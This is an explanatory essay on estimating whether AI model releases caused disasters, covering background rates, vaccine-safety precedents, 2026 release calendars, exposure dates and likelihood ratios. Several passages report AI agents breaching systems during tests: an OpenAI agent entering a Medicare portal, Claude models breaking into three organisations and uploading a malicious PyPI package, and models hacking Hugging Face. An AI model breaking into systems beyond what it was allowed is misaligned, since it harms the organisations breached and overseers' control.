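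Heavy tails make averages of damage unreliable, because a single event can dominate them. In 2025, the number of natural disasters was 5% below its long-run average, but recorded deaths, at 16,607, were 71% below theirs. In 2024, there were 16,753 deaths compared with an average of 65,566, mainly because no mass disaster occurred, according to ReliefWeb's *2024 Disasters in Numbers*. With the heaviest tails, the average event size is mathematically infinite. *Logarithmic resilience risk metrics that address the huge variations in blackout cost* (2025) explains that the average is hard to estimate even when the tails are somewhat lighter.

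Because disaster sizes are heavy-tailed, the background rate should be a count of events above a fixed size, not an average amount of damage. A new record can also be far larger than the old one without any new kind of cause. The size of a disaster is evidence that AI was involved only if AI makes large disasters more likely relative to small ones.

### Stating the uncertainty

Suppose the figure of 12 explosions a year comes from 60 explosions in five years. For a Poisson count, a rough 95% range is the count plus or minus twice its square root, which here is 45 to 75. That gives 9 to 15 explosions a year, and a 29% to 44% chance of at least one within 14 days. If the variance of the counts is twice their mean, the margin is √2 times as wide, and the range becomes about 8 to 16 a year.

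The disaster rate can be above zero even if the record contains no events. At a rate of 3/n a year, n years would pass without a disaster about 5% of the time, so 3/n is a rough upper limit. Twenty years without a disaster are compatible with a rate of up to 0.15 a year.

These ranges cover only chance variation. Missing records can cause larger errors, and they always make the estimated background rate too low and a coincidence seem less likely than it is. If the source misses a third of all explosions, the true rate is 18 a year and the chance of at least one within 14 days is 50%.

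### The precedent of vaccine safety

Public-health officials have faced the same problem, because when millions of people receive a vaccine, some will fall ill soon afterwards by chance. In 2006 Israel interrupted its flu vaccination campaign after four people died within 24 hours of their injections. All four were at high risk because of their age and existing illnesses. Later analysis showed that chance could account for about 20 deaths within 24 hours of vaccination in that population.

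Black, Eskola and colleagues (2009), in *Importance of background rates of disease in assessment of vaccine safety*, recounted this episode in *The Lancet* as countries began mass vaccination against pandemic H1N1 flu. They calculated in advance how many illnesses would follow vaccination by coincidence:

expected cases = people vaccinated × background rate × length of the window

The rates came from published studies and from medical databases in several countries. Each year in Britain, for example, about 1.87 people in 100,000 develop Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder that can cause paralysis. At that rate, the expected number of cases among 10 million vaccinated people in a six-week window is 10,000,000 × 1.87/100,000 × 42/365, or 21.5.

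| Coincidental event | People vaccinated | Within 1 day | Within 7 days | Within 6 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guillain-Barré syndrome | 10 million | 0.51 | 3.58 | 21.5 |
| Optic neuritis (inflammation of the optic nerve) | 10 million women and girls | 2.05 | 14.4 | 86.3 |
| Miscarriage | 1 million pregnant women | 397 | 2,780 | 16,684 |
| Sudden death | 10 million | 0.14 | 0.98 | 5.75 |

Black and colleagues note that the miscarriage figures are probably too high, because women are not equally likely to receive the vaccine at every stage of pregnancy. They also predicted at least 200 coincidental cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome if the United States vaccinated 100 million people. News coverage of even a fraction of these cases would probably have caused intense public concern.

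During an earlier campaign against meningococcal disease, New Zealand compared observed cases with expected ones as vaccinations went on, and was able to show no excess. Such a comparison works only if observed and expected cases are counted by the same rules. When researchers checked hospital records of Guillain-Barré syndrome from 1992 to 1994, they rejected 31% of the cases and called only 14% definite. An expected count based on unchecked records could therefore hide a real excess among checked cases. A false excess is also possible, since one publicised case can prompt a wave of reports. After a disaster that people blame on AI, journalists may likewise cover small outages they would have ignored a month earlier.

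Unadjusted background rates can produce many false alarms. *Bias, Precision and Timeliness of Historical (Background) Rate Comparison Methods* tested comparisons with historical rates for several vaccines and found false-positive rates of up to 100% in some scenarios without adjustment. Adjusting for age and sex, or measuring the background rate around a visit to a doctor, reduced the false-positive rate to about 50%. The equivalent for AI would be to measure the background rate of disasters in the seasons and on the weekdays when companies usually release models.

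A suspected cause may still have a real effect even when many cases would be expected without it. cme30.eu's *Meta-analysis finds small excess risk of paralysis disorder* reports a later analysis in which Guillain-Barré syndrome was 2.35 times as common in the 42 days after H1N1 vaccination as in a later period. The excess was about 1.6 cases per million people, or 16 in 10 million, which someone could easily have overlooked among some 20 coincidental cases. By these figures, the vaccine accounted for about 57% of the cases in those 42 days and the other 43% would have occurred anyway, but timing alone could not show which patients the vaccine had harmed.

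In *Estimating background rates of Guillain-Barré Syndrome in Ontario*, Deeks, Lim and colleagues (2011) set out to estimate how many cases would occur by coincidence after vaccination and how many more to expect if the vaccine did cause the illness. An analyst of AI disasters needs the same two estimates but has much less data. A vaccination campaign exposes millions of people on different dates and leaves others unexposed, whereas a public model release can reach users everywhere on the same day. Without an unexposed group, the analyst has to compare the days just after a release with other days.

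## How often a disaster falls near an AI release by chance

In 2026, developers released models so often that most days fell within a week of at least one release. A disaster on a randomly chosen day would therefore probably have come soon after a release, whatever its cause. The frequent releases also left few other days to compare with the days just after a release, which makes such a comparison less reliable.

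The background rate gives the chance that a disaster follows a particular release. Coverage is the share of days that fall inside the window after at least one release or other AI event. If AI has no influence on when disasters happen, coverage is also the chance that a particular disaster falls inside a window, however rare that kind of disaster is. If coverage is 80%, a once-in-a-century explosion and a minor power cut each have an 80% chance of falling inside one.

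### Releases on random dates

Suppose n releases fall on random days of the year, and the window lasts w days, counting release day as the first. Any given day has a chance of w/365 of falling inside the window of a particular release. By the same approximation as in the Poisson model, its chance of falling outside all n windows is close to exp(−n × w / 365). So

coverage = 1 − exp(−n × w / 365)

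With 30 releases a year and a 14-day window, n × w / 365 is 1.15 and coverage is about 68%. Coverage depends only on the product of n and w, so 60 releases a year with a seven-day window also give about 68%.

Coverage can be higher or lower than this if the release dates are not random. Thirty evenly spaced releases would come about 12 days apart, so their 14-day windows would cover the whole year. If all thirty fell on the same day, they would cover only 14 days, or about 4% of the year. An analyst who has the actual dates should count the covered days.

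### The 2026 release calendar

The calendar below starts from a table by Epoch AI, a research organisation whose Capabilities Index combines many benchmark scores into a single scale. The table lists 58 models from 2026, released on 45 different dates between 27 January and 13 August. For later months, the dates of OpenAI's models come from endoflife.date, which tracks the models available through the company's programming interface (API). DemandSphere's *Changelog* (2026) gives the date for Claude Haiku 5.5, FORSMILE's *今週のAIニュース8選* (2026) the date for Mistral Large 4, and ETV Bharat's *From Wearable Agent To Heavy Coding* (2026) the date for Muse Ember. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) gives the other November dates. Together these sources give 73 models on 57 dates.

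| Month | Releases, by day of the month | Days within seven days of a release |
|---|---|---|
| January | 27 Kimi K2.5 | 5 of 31 |
| February | 5 GPT-5.3 Codex, Claude Opus 4.6; 11 GLM-5; 12 MiniMax-M2.5; 16 Qwen 3.5 Plus; 17 Claude Sonnet 4.6, Grok 4.20; 19 Gemini 3.1 Pro; 25 Qwen 3.5 Flash | 26 of 28 |
| March | 3 Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite; 5 GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4 Pro; 17 GPT-5.4 Mini, GPT-5.4 Nano; 18 MiniMax-M2.7; 31 Qwen 3.6 Plus | 20 of 31 |
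| April | 2 Gemma 4 31B; 7 GLM-5.1; 8 Muse Spark; 14 Qwen 3.6 35B; 16 Claude Opus 4.7; 17 Grok 4.3 Beta; 20 Kimi K2.6, Qwen 3.6 Max; 23 GPT-5.5, GPT-5.5 Pro; 24 DeepSeek-V4-Pro; 27 Qwen 3.6 Flash; 28 Mistral Medium 3.5 | 30 of 30 |
| May | 5 GPT-5.5 Instant; 19 Gemini 3.5 Flash, Qwen3.7-Max; 28 Claude Opus 4.8 | 22 of 31 |
| June | 1 MiniMax-M3; 2 Qwen3.7-Plus; 4 Nemotron 3 Ultra; 9 Claude Fable 5; 12 Kimi K2.7 Code; 16 GLM-5.2; 30 Claude Sonnet 5 | 23 of 30 |
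| July | 8 Grok 4.5; 9 GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna, Muse Spark 1.1; 15 Inkling, Inkling-Small; 16 Kimi K3; 21 Gemini 3.6 Flash, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite; 24 Claude Opus 5; 31 DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731 | 30 of 31 |
| August | 2 Qwen 3.8 Max; 5 Muse Spark 1.2; 12 Grok 4.6; 13 Gemini 3.7 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 | 19 of 31 |
| September | 3 GPT-6 Astra; 22 GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna; 29 GPT-6.1 Sol | 16 of 30 |
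| October | 7 Claude Haiku 5.5; 26 GPT-6.1 Terra; 29 Mistral Large 4 | 18 of 31 |
| November, to the 18th | 9 Claude Fable 5.2, Muse Ember; 10 Gemini 4 Carbon; 12 Gemini 4 Hydrogen; 16 Qwen4-Max; 17 GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol; 18 Gemini 4 Neon | 14 of 18 |

After 13 August, the calendar includes only generally available language models with a confirmed release day. It excludes models restricted to approved users, such as GPT-6 Cyber. Gemini 4 Carbon is listed under 10 November, when it became generally available, although Google had announced it for selected cybersecurity defenders on 28 October, as FORSMILE reported. The calendar is missing several models released between mid-August and early October, including Claude Fable 5.1, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, so its counts for those weeks are minimums.

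Sources sometimes give different release dates for the same model. Epoch AI dates GPT-5.4 Mini to 17 March, but OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) give 18 March for its arrival in ChatGPT. For o1, Epoch AI gives 17 December 2024 and endoflife.date gives 5 December. A one-day difference rarely matters with a 14-day window, but a 12-day difference can move a disaster into or out of it.

### Counting the days

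Of the 322 days from 1 January to 18 November, 223 (69%) fall within seven days of a release and 283 (88%) within fourteen, counting release day as the first day. Every day from 27 January to 26 August falls within fourteen days of a release.

The table compares these counts with the formula, using the length of each period in place of 365.

| Period | Release dates | Within seven days: counted | Within seven days: formula | Within fourteen days: counted | Within fourteen days: formula |
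|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 January to 31 July (212 days) | 41 | 156 (74%) | 74% | 190 (90%) | 93% |
| 10 August to 6 October (58 days) | 5 | 31 (53%) | 45% | 46 (79%) | 70% |
| 1 January to 18 November (322 days) | 57 | 223 (69%) | 71% | 283 (88%) | 92% |

The formula works well over the longer periods, provided that n is the number of release dates, not models. Two models released on the same day have the same window, so the second adds no coverage. Using all 73 models would put seven-day coverage for the 322 days at 80%, when the true figure is 69%.

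The number of days that fall near a release depends on how complete the list of releases is. In a first count using 12 release dates, not all of them confirmed, 42 of the 58 days from 10 August to 6 October fell within seven days of a release, and 54 fell within fourteen. With only the confirmed dates, the figures are 31 and 46, and 46 is still nearly four-fifths of the days. The true figures are probably closer to the first count, because the confirmed list lacks several known releases.

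A coverage figure from an earlier year may also be too low. Epoch AI's table lists 30 release dates in the first seven months of 2025 and 41 in the same months of 2026. If the release dates were random, that increase alone would raise seven-day coverage from 63% to 74%.

### What counts as an AI event

Coverage is much lower if the suspicion concerns one model named in advance. GPT-6 Astra came out on 3 September, so only 7 of those 58 days, or 12%, fall within seven days of its release. Naming a company in advance lowers coverage less, because large developers release models often. The next table uses the full 322 days, starting with Astra alone and gradually adding more kinds of event.

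| Events that count | Within seven days | Within fourteen days |
|---|---|---|
| Release of GPT-6 Astra | 7 (2%) | 14 (4%) |
| Release of any OpenAI model in the calendar | 72 (22%) | 131 (41%) |
| Any release in the calendar | 223 (69%) | 283 (88%) |
| The same, plus OpenAI's other API models | 242 (75%) | 296 (92%) |
| The same, plus changes in OpenAI's release notes and three other AI events | 263 (82%) | 310 (96%) |

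The fourth row adds models for speech, images and restricted uses such as cybersecurity. The changes in the last row include shorter thinking times, a new default personality and the retirement of old models. Few people would list such changes as major AI events beforehand, but someone looking for an explanation might pick one afterwards. For example, on 11 March OpenAI withdrew the GPT-5.1 models from ChatGPT and moved existing conversations to newer models, and someone could easily blame that switch for a failure the next day.

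The three other events are a capability announcement for AI Co-Mathematician, an unreleased Google DeepMind system that Epoch AI lists under 8 May; Google's limited launch of Carbon on 28 October; and the return of Claude Fable 5 on 1 July after a 19-day government suspension. Codingwithroby (2026), a newsletter for programmers, included Fable 5 in a list of five frontier models that "shipped or came back online" within sixteen days.

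Benchmark records add fewer dates to the calendar of AI events than their number suggests, because many are set by newly released models. The lead on Epoch AI's index changed hands 17 times after February 2024, and each leader stayed on top for a median of about seven weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*. Epoch AI plots each record at the model's release date, so these records add no dates beyond the releases themselves. But there are many benchmarks, and testers often publish scores days or weeks after a release. An analyst who accepts a record on any benchmark also has to include those publication dates.

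Reports of agents behaving oddly are harder to count, partly because one anomaly can have several dates. The Kiro outage, for example, reached the press two months after it happened, and someone could connect either date with a later disaster. The reports from 2026 discussed so far have these dates:

- 20 February
- one week in March
- 19 July

The first and last on this list add nothing to the seven-day count, because the days after them already fall inside release windows. The list is far from complete, so the true density of reported anomalies is higher. If anomalies and late benchmark results together added one random date a week, seven-day coverage would rise from the 82% in the last row to about 93%.

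The choice of model list can have an even larger effect. Amar Ujala's *एआई की रेस हुई तेज* (2026) counts 44 major models from Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta in 2026, 12 of them between 7 October and 18 November. LMMarketCap's *Model Release Velocity*, which includes many minor variants, counts 59 models in September and 280 from January to October. If those 280 had been released on random dates, about 60% of days would have had a release, and over 99% would have fallen within seven days of one. With a list that long, an analyst could learn almost nothing from seeing that a disaster followed an AI release.

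### Naming the model after the disaster

Suppose a refinery explodes on 7 September 2026, and people blame GPT-6 Astra, which came out four days earlier. They choose Astra because it is the latest major release. If the refinery had exploded on 26 September, they would probably have blamed GPT-6 Sol or GPT-6 Luna, and on 14 November they could have blamed Gemini 4 Hydrogen. The relevant figure is therefore the 69% of the year's days that fall within seven days after at least one release in the calendar, not the 2% that fall within seven days after Astra's.

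An analyst can still single out a model after the disaster has happened if the reason has nothing to do with timing. Suppose the refinery's records show that Astra was the only AI model with access to its control system. The analyst can then ignore other developers' releases, because the refinery would have been using Astra whenever it exploded. The relevant date is when Astra gained access, which may differ from its public release date.

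A public warning from before the disaster is a weaker reason to count fewer releases. A post on 3 September that predicted an accident involving Astra names the model in advance, but if people post similar predictions about every major model, readers will remember only the one that an accident happened to follow. In that case, the analyst has to count every release that attracted such a warning, which may be most releases.

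### Weekdays and holidays

Developers mostly release models on working days. Of the 57 dates in the calendar, 19 are Tuesdays and 15 are Thursdays. Only one falls on a weekend (Sunday 2 August), compared with about 16 expected if the dates were random.

The 322 days contain 46 of each day of the week. A release came out on 41% of Tuesdays and on no Saturdays, so a disaster on a Tuesday is much more likely to share its date with a release. This pattern has little effect on a seven-day window, which always contains one of each day, but it matters for a shorter one. Statistical tests should also account for the day of the week, since some disasters are more common on working days.

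Releases also pause around the New Year. Epoch AI's table lists none between 22 December 2025 and 27 January 2026, and it has similar gaps from 26 December 2024 to 20 January 2025 and from 13 December 2023 to 25 January 2024. If the 57 releases of 2026 had come at a constant rate, the chance of a gap as long as the latest one would have been about 0.2% from any given starting point.

Annual coverage is therefore the wrong figure for a disaster in early January, when a release in the previous week would be unusual, or in April 2026, when every day fell within seven days of a release. For a particular disaster, the analyst should count how many days in the surrounding weeks fell within seven days of a release. If releases regularly pause at that time of year, the analyst should also count such days in the same weeks of other years.

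## Choosing the exposure date and the time window

The right exposure date depends on how the AI is supposed to have caused the disaster. Lists of AI events mostly give public release dates, because those are easy to find, but a model can do harm weeks before its public release and may not reach a particular system until months after it.

### Candidate dates for one model

The table lists six candidate dates, the suspicion each one fits, and the corresponding date for GPT-6 Astra. A model's *weights* are the numbers set during training, and anyone who has them can run a copy.

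| Candidate date | Suspicion that makes it the right one | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| End of training | A thief or an insider misused the finished model | Not public |
| First internal use | An agent did harm during the developer's own tests or work | Before 7 August 2026 |
| Limited preview | A selected customer misused the model or lost control of it | 3 September |
| Public release | A member of the public misused the model | Within days of 3 September |
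| Release of weights | Someone removed the safeguards from a private copy | None announced |
| Connection to the system that failed | An agent, an AI component or an AI-made change broke that system | Different for each user |

On 7 August, OpenAI warned in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that Astra might have reached a "Critical" level of cyber capability, one level above its earlier models. It based the warning on tests from the preceding few days. It also paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, which shows that the model was already in use inside the company. OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026) and announced the release two days later in its *Safety overview* (2026). According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), only a limited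 set of organisations got the model at first, with paying ChatGPT users and outside developers to follow "in the coming days".

The dates of the warning and the rating can serve as exposure dates when the suspected cause is how people reacted to them. For example, if a bank's systems failed because its engineers rushed out security patches after reading the warning, the exposure date is 7 August. Neither date works when the suspected cause is Astra itself, because the warning and the rating gave nobody new access to it.

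A model can also have exposure dates later than its release. On 29 September, OpenAI (2026) added a section to Astra's safety documentation about "dots", always-on agents that run on the model. If a dot is the suspected cause, the exposure date should be the day its owner switched it on. For a fault in AI-written code, it is the day the code went into service, even if the fault then stays hidden for months, as Microsoft's July defect did.

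The end of training is hard to date because developers keep training a model after a usable version exists. An agent may also act through software tools while it trains. OpenAI had paused a large training run for future versions of Astra for safety reasons, and restarted it on 28 August. If an agent escaped during such a run, the exposure date would be the start of the run.

### The ChatGPT outage on launch day

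ChatGPT failed for some users on the morning of 3 September 2026, while people were waiting for the launch of Astra. OpenAI had posted cryptic teasers shortly before, and some people speculated that preparations for the launch had overloaded its servers. Such preparations can cause an outage before the launch itself, so the exposure date for this suspicion is when OpenAI began changing its servers. That date would be in the company's internal records.

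Anthropic and SpaceXAI began reporting problems with their chatbots, Claude and Grok, shortly after 9:25 a.m. Eastern time, and OpenAI reported problems with ChatGPT at 10:43 the same morning, according to *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages* (Ticong, 2026). If the reported times reflect when the failures began, ChatGPT's failure cannot have caused the other two, but users who switched from Claude and Grok might have put extra load on ChatGPT. OpenAI blamed a routing error, while SpaceXAI blamed an outage at its Memphis computing centre and apologised to its "compute partners". No company linked the failures, and Ticong notes that their timing does not establish a common cause. The public explanations also do not make clear whether work on a launch led to the routing error.

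An analyst who mixes time zones can get even the order of the failures wrong. ITPro gives the times in Pacific time, with the first problems at 6:23 a.m. and the last at 7:45. Taking ChatGPT's time from one article and Claude's from the other, without converting them to the same time zone, would make it appear that ChatGPT failed first.

### Event dates and disclosure dates

An AI incident often becomes public long after it happens. The table compares two cases from 2026. In one, an OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, during an internal test. In the other, Claude models broke into the systems of three organisations during Anthropic's cybersecurity tests.

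| Stage | Medicare portal | Anthropic's tests |
|---|---|---|
| Breach | 18 June | From April |
| Developer found it | 11 August | 23–24 July |
| Developer sent a notice | 10 September | 27 July |
| Public announcement | Late September | 30 July |

The Medicare breach happened at about 4 to 5 a.m. Canberra time on 19 June, when it was still 18 June in the United States, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* gives the date OpenAI discovered the breach and puts the notice 84 days after the breach itself. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that OpenAI attributed the gap between discovery and notice to "validating and investigating the facts". The notice went to a public mailbox, where staff first saw it the following afternoon. The agency that runs the portal reported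 the breach to Australia's cyber-intelligence service on 15 September, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*.

If one of the agency's payment systems had failed on 12 September, an analyst who dated the breach by OpenAI's email would have found a lag of two days instead of the true 86. The email's date would be the right one to use only if the analyst suspected that people's response to the email had caused the failure. The agency's security staff were already tightening its defences by 14 September, and a mistake in that work could also have caused a failure.

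The date on a database entry can also mislead. The OECD entry *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) is dated 1 September, but its text places the breaches between April and July. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September, according to *GPT-6 Astra goes critical and OpenAI keeps the key* (2026). A researcher who downloaded only the dates would conclude that Claude models had broken into three organisations on the day of a Claude launch.

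Disclosures also cluster because one prompts another. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. That disclosure led Anthropic to begin reviewing its own tests two days later, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). In *Fortune*, Nolan (2026) called Anthropic the second major AI lab that month to disclose such hacks. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler cautioned that two disclosures in nine days "do not establish an industry pattern". OpenAI found the Medicare breach in a review that it also began after the Hugging Face attack. An unrelated disaster in late July would have seemed to follow a burst of AI misbehaviour, although part of that burst was an increase in reporting.

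Using disclosure dates can also hide a real connection. The two affected organisations that Anthropic reached had not noticed the intrusions, so neither could have linked an earlier unexplained fault to Claude. One of the three models was an internal research model, which would not appear in a calendar of public releases.

The analyst should record the dates of the event, its discovery and its disclosure separately, and measure the lag from the date the hypothesis implies. Accepting whichever date is closest to the disaster makes a chance match more likely. For a breach on 18 June that was discovered on 11 August and disclosed on 10 September, seven-day windows after all three dates cover 21 days, compared with seven for the breach date alone. Developers may also delay a disclosure to suit their interests.

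### Lessons from event studies in finance

Economists face a similar choice of dates in *event studies*, which measure how news such as an earnings announcement affects a company's share price. The procedure in MacKinlay's *Event Studies in Economics and Finance* (1997) starts with defining the event and the window around it. The researcher then estimates the shares' normal return, which is the return expected without the event, and subtracts it from the actual return. Researchers usually estimate the normal return from an earlier period, such as the 120 days before the window, so that the event doesn't distort the estimate.

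MacKinlay's example covers 600 earnings announcements by 30 large American companies. The window runs from 20 days before each announcement to 20 days after it, and the normal return is estimated from the 250 trading days before the window. Researchers studying a single announcement usually include at least the following day, because companies sometimes announce results after the market closes. The window for an AI release also needs to include the following day, because an evening launch in California falls on the next day in Asia.

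Short windows work well for share prices because investors react quickly to news. Kothari and Warner (2006), in *Econometrics of Event Studies*, call short-window methods "quite reliable" but find serious limitations in studies with long windows, usually a year or more. One reason is that random price movements accumulate. If daily movements are independent, the variance of their sum over L days is L times the variance for one day, so the typical random movement grows with the square root of L. It is five times as large over 25 days as over one, which makes a price change of a given size harder to distinguish from noise.

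A longer window has a similar drawback for disasters because it includes more coincidences. Suppose a hospital connects a new agent to its network about once a month, on random dates. An analyst expects that 60% of agent-caused failures will occur on the day of connection, 85% within seven days and 95% within thirty. The coverage formula gives the chance that a failure with another cause falls inside each window.

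| Window | Failures caused by an agent | Other failures | Likelihood ratio if the failure falls inside |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 60% | 3% | 19 |
| 7 days | 85% | 21% | 4 |
| 30 days | 95% | 63% | 1.5 |

The one-day window gives the strongest evidence when a failure falls inside it, but it misses 40% of the failures that agents cause. With that window, a failure on the third day would count as evidence that the agent was not the cause, with a likelihood ratio of 40/97, or about 0.4. For AI-written code that fails only when a rare condition triggers it, timing is weak evidence whichever window the analyst chooses, because a one-day window would miss nearly every case and a window of several months would include almost as many coincidences as real effects.

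Past incidents can suggest how long the time window should be. In one of Anthropic's tests, Claude uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public repository of Python software. The package stayed online for about an hour, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. A window of hours after the upload makes sense for damage that such a package does as soon as it runs. The window should be longer for an attack that uses stolen passwords, because the attacker can wait before using them.

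Event studies also deal with *confounding events*, which are other events in the same window that could explain the result. A study of stock splits by the economist Eugene Fama and colleagues, which MacKinlay cites, removed the effects of simultaneous dividend increases. After a disaster, the analyst should list software updates, storms, staff changes and anything else in the window that could have caused it. The analyst has to treat each rival cause as a separate hypothesis, because someone investigating a single disaster can't drop doubtful cases the way a researcher with hundreds of share prices can.

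### How the choice goes wrong

An analyst who has already seen the dates can widen the window until it includes a release. When ChatGPT failed on 3 September 2025, SQ Magazine reported that the outage came "shortly after" the launch of GPT-5, which was 27 days earlier, on 7 August. At the release rate of the first seven months of 2025, about 98% of days would fall within 27 days of a release, by the coverage formula.

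It is hard for readers to detect when an analyst has tried several windows and reported only the one with the highest likelihood ratio. Suppose a hospital's network fails on the sixth day after an AI agent is connected to it. The likelihood ratio is about 0.4 with a one-day window, 4 with a seven-day window and 1.5 with a thirty-day window. If the analyst reports only the seven-day result, readers will not know that a failure on the twenty-fifth day would also have counted as a match, under the thirty-day window. The analyst should report every window tried and explain which one fits the mechanism best.

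Switching between exposure dates has the same effect. From 7 August to 5 October 2026, a seven-day window after Astra's release covers 7 of 60 days, or 12%. Adding windows after the warning, the restart of the training run, the Critical rating and the announcement of dots raises the total to 27 days, or 45%. Even though all the dates are real, nearly half of all disasters in that period would fall in one of these windows by chance.

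An analyst who knows when the disaster happened can describe the suspected mechanism to a colleague who doesn't know the date of the disaster or the deployment, and then use the time window the colleague proposes.

### A mirror window and a placebo product

A *mirror window* is a period just before the exposure date, equal in length to the window after it. Failures in that period show how often the system breaks down anyway. If a payment network had four failures in the two weeks before an agent was connected and four in the two weeks after, the timing gives little reason to blame the agent. Vaccine researchers have developed this kind of comparison into a method called the self-controlled case series.

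ChatGPT's record before September 2026 serves a similar purpose, although it is not a matched window. OpenAI attributed an outage on 23 July to failed network maintenance at a supplier and another, two days later, to an incompatible configuration update. In an earlier outage, a change to traffic routing made ChatGPT unavailable on the web for about 40 minutes, according to OpenAI. OpenAI's *Increased errors in the API* reports that a routing fault also disrupted requests from outside developers for 13 minutes on 24 June 2025. These two routing faults show that such errors can occur at OpenAI without an Astra launch.

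A mirror window can mislead if the exposure date is wrong. If the suspicion is about internal use, the week before Astra's public release is a poor comparison, because OpenAI was already using the model. Financial researchers look at prices before an announcement partly because investors may have learned the news early. Likewise, if failures become more frequent just before a release, the AI may have been active sooner than the analyst assumed, or something else may be causing the failures. A mirror window can also mislead if engineers waited for an unstable system to settle before connecting an agent. The window would then contain unusually few failures, making the agent look more harmful than it was.

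The other check is to repeat the whole calculation with the release dates of a *placebo product*, one that could not have caused the disaster but comes out on a similar schedule. Suppose 15 of 20 power-grid failures fall within a week after an AI release, and 14 of the 20 fall within a week after a new version of a phone game. The match with AI releases then probably reflects how often companies release products, or a tendency for releases and grid failures to cluster on the same weekdays or in the same seasons.

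The placebo has to be unconnected with the disaster. Claude Fable 5.1, which came out two days before ChatGPT's outage of 3 September, would be a poor placebo for Astra. Anthropic does not run OpenAI's servers, but Fable 5.1 was among the models that failed that morning, according to ITPro, and its users may have moved to ChatGPT. A phone game that uses neither company's services would be a better choice.

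### Averaging over uncertain dates

Sometimes the evidence does not show which exposure date is right. Suppose a port's cargo system fails, and an analyst suspects a particular AI model. If the model caused the failure, someone with preview access may have used it to attack the port, a member of the public may have done so after the general release, or a contractor's agent running on the model may have broken the system by accident. The contractor remembers connecting the agent the day before the failure, but no log confirms it.

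The analyst gives each route a weight, which is the probability that the failure happened by that route, assuming that the AI caused it and ignoring the timing. Each route also has its own likelihood ratio, and all three ratios must have the same denominator, the chance that a failure without AI involvement would have happened on that day.

| Exposure date | Weight | Likelihood ratio | Weight × ratio |
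|---|---|---|---|
| Limited preview | 0.3 | 1.2 | 0.36 |
| Public release | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.45 |
| Connection to the cargo system | 0.2 | 6 | 1.20 |
| Total | 1.0 | | 2.01 |

The likelihood ratio for "the AI caused it" is the weighted average, about 2, because the ratio of 6 applies only to the contractor's agent. If the prior probability of an AI cause was 5%, or odds of 1 to 19, a ratio of 2 raises it to about 10%, whereas a ratio of 6 would have raised it to 24%.

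The calculation also shows that the port's access records are the next thing to look for. The connection accounts for 1.20 of the average likelihood ratio of 2.01, so if the AI did cause the failure, there is now a 60% chance that the contractor's agent was responsible. If the records prove that nobody connected the agent, only two of the three routes remain, and the prior probability that the AI was to blame falls to about 4%. The weights on those two routes become 0.375 and 0.625, and the average likelihood ratio falls to about 1, so the timing would have little or no effect on that probability.

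## Turning one coincidence into a likelihood ratio

Once an analyst has chosen a window and counted its coverage, working out what a single coincidence is worth takes one division. The coverage, c, is the chance that an unrelated disaster falls inside the window. If the AI caused the disaster, that chance is a different number, q, which depends on how quickly the AI would do this kind of harm. So

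likelihood ratio = q/c

The probability q cannot exceed 1, so the ratio cannot exceed 1/c, even if the analyst is certain that the AI would have acted within the window.

In the 2026 calendar, 69% of days fell within seven days of a release. The timing of a disaster in the week after some release therefore gives a likelihood ratio of at most 1/0.69, or about 1.4. If someone had named GPT-6 Astra in advance, the window would cover 7 of the 58 days from 10 August to 6 October, and the maximum would be 58/7, or about 8.3. If the prior odds that Astra was the cause were 1 to 1,000, even a ratio of 8.3 would raise the probability to only 0.8%.

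The true ratio for "a release" is probably below 1.4, because a disaster that one model causes slowly can still fall within a week of another model's release. If half of all AI-caused disasters come within a week of the release responsible, and the rest match some release 69% of the time by chance, q is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.69, or about 0.85, and the ratio is only 1.2.

A disaster outside the window has a likelihood ratio of (1 − q)/(1 − c). An analyst who expected 90% of disasters caused by Astra to come within a week would get 0.10/0.88, or about 0.11, for a disaster that came later, which cuts the odds to about a ninth of their previous value.

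### Using the exact lag

With a seven-day window, a lag of one hour and a lag of six days give the same ratio. An analyst who has a clear idea of how the harm would develop can use the exact lag instead. The formula compares two *densities*, which here are probabilities per day:

likelihood ratio = f(t)/b(t)

Here f(t) is the probability density at a lag of t days if the AI caused the disaster, and b(t) is the density if it did not. If an unrelated disaster is equally likely to come at any time in a period of T days, b(t) is 1/T.

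Suppose a water company connects an agent to its control system and the system fails within 60 days, so b(t) is 1/60. If the agent acts fast, with an average delay of two days, f(t) is ½ × exp(−t/2). The slow mechanism in the table is a hidden fault whose daily chance of causing a failure halves about every three weeks. The last column is for an analyst who gives the fast mechanism 90% weight and the slow one 10%.

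| Lag | Fast mechanism | Slow mechanism | 90% fast, 10% slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 18 | 2.2 | 17 |
| 3 days | 6.7 | 2.1 | 6.2 |
| 7 days | 0.9 | 1.8 | 1.0 |
| 14 days | 0.03 | 1.5 | 0.17 |
| 30 days | Almost 0 | 0.9 | 0.09 |

The ratio of 18 for a one-day lag is well above the cap for a seven-day window because using the exact lag gives more weight to early failures and less to late ones. Averaged over the first seven days, the ratio for the fast mechanism is still 8.3, the same as q/c for a seven-day window. Like a window, the curve f(t) has to come from the mechanism, because an analyst who places its peak at the time of the disaster can get almost any ratio.

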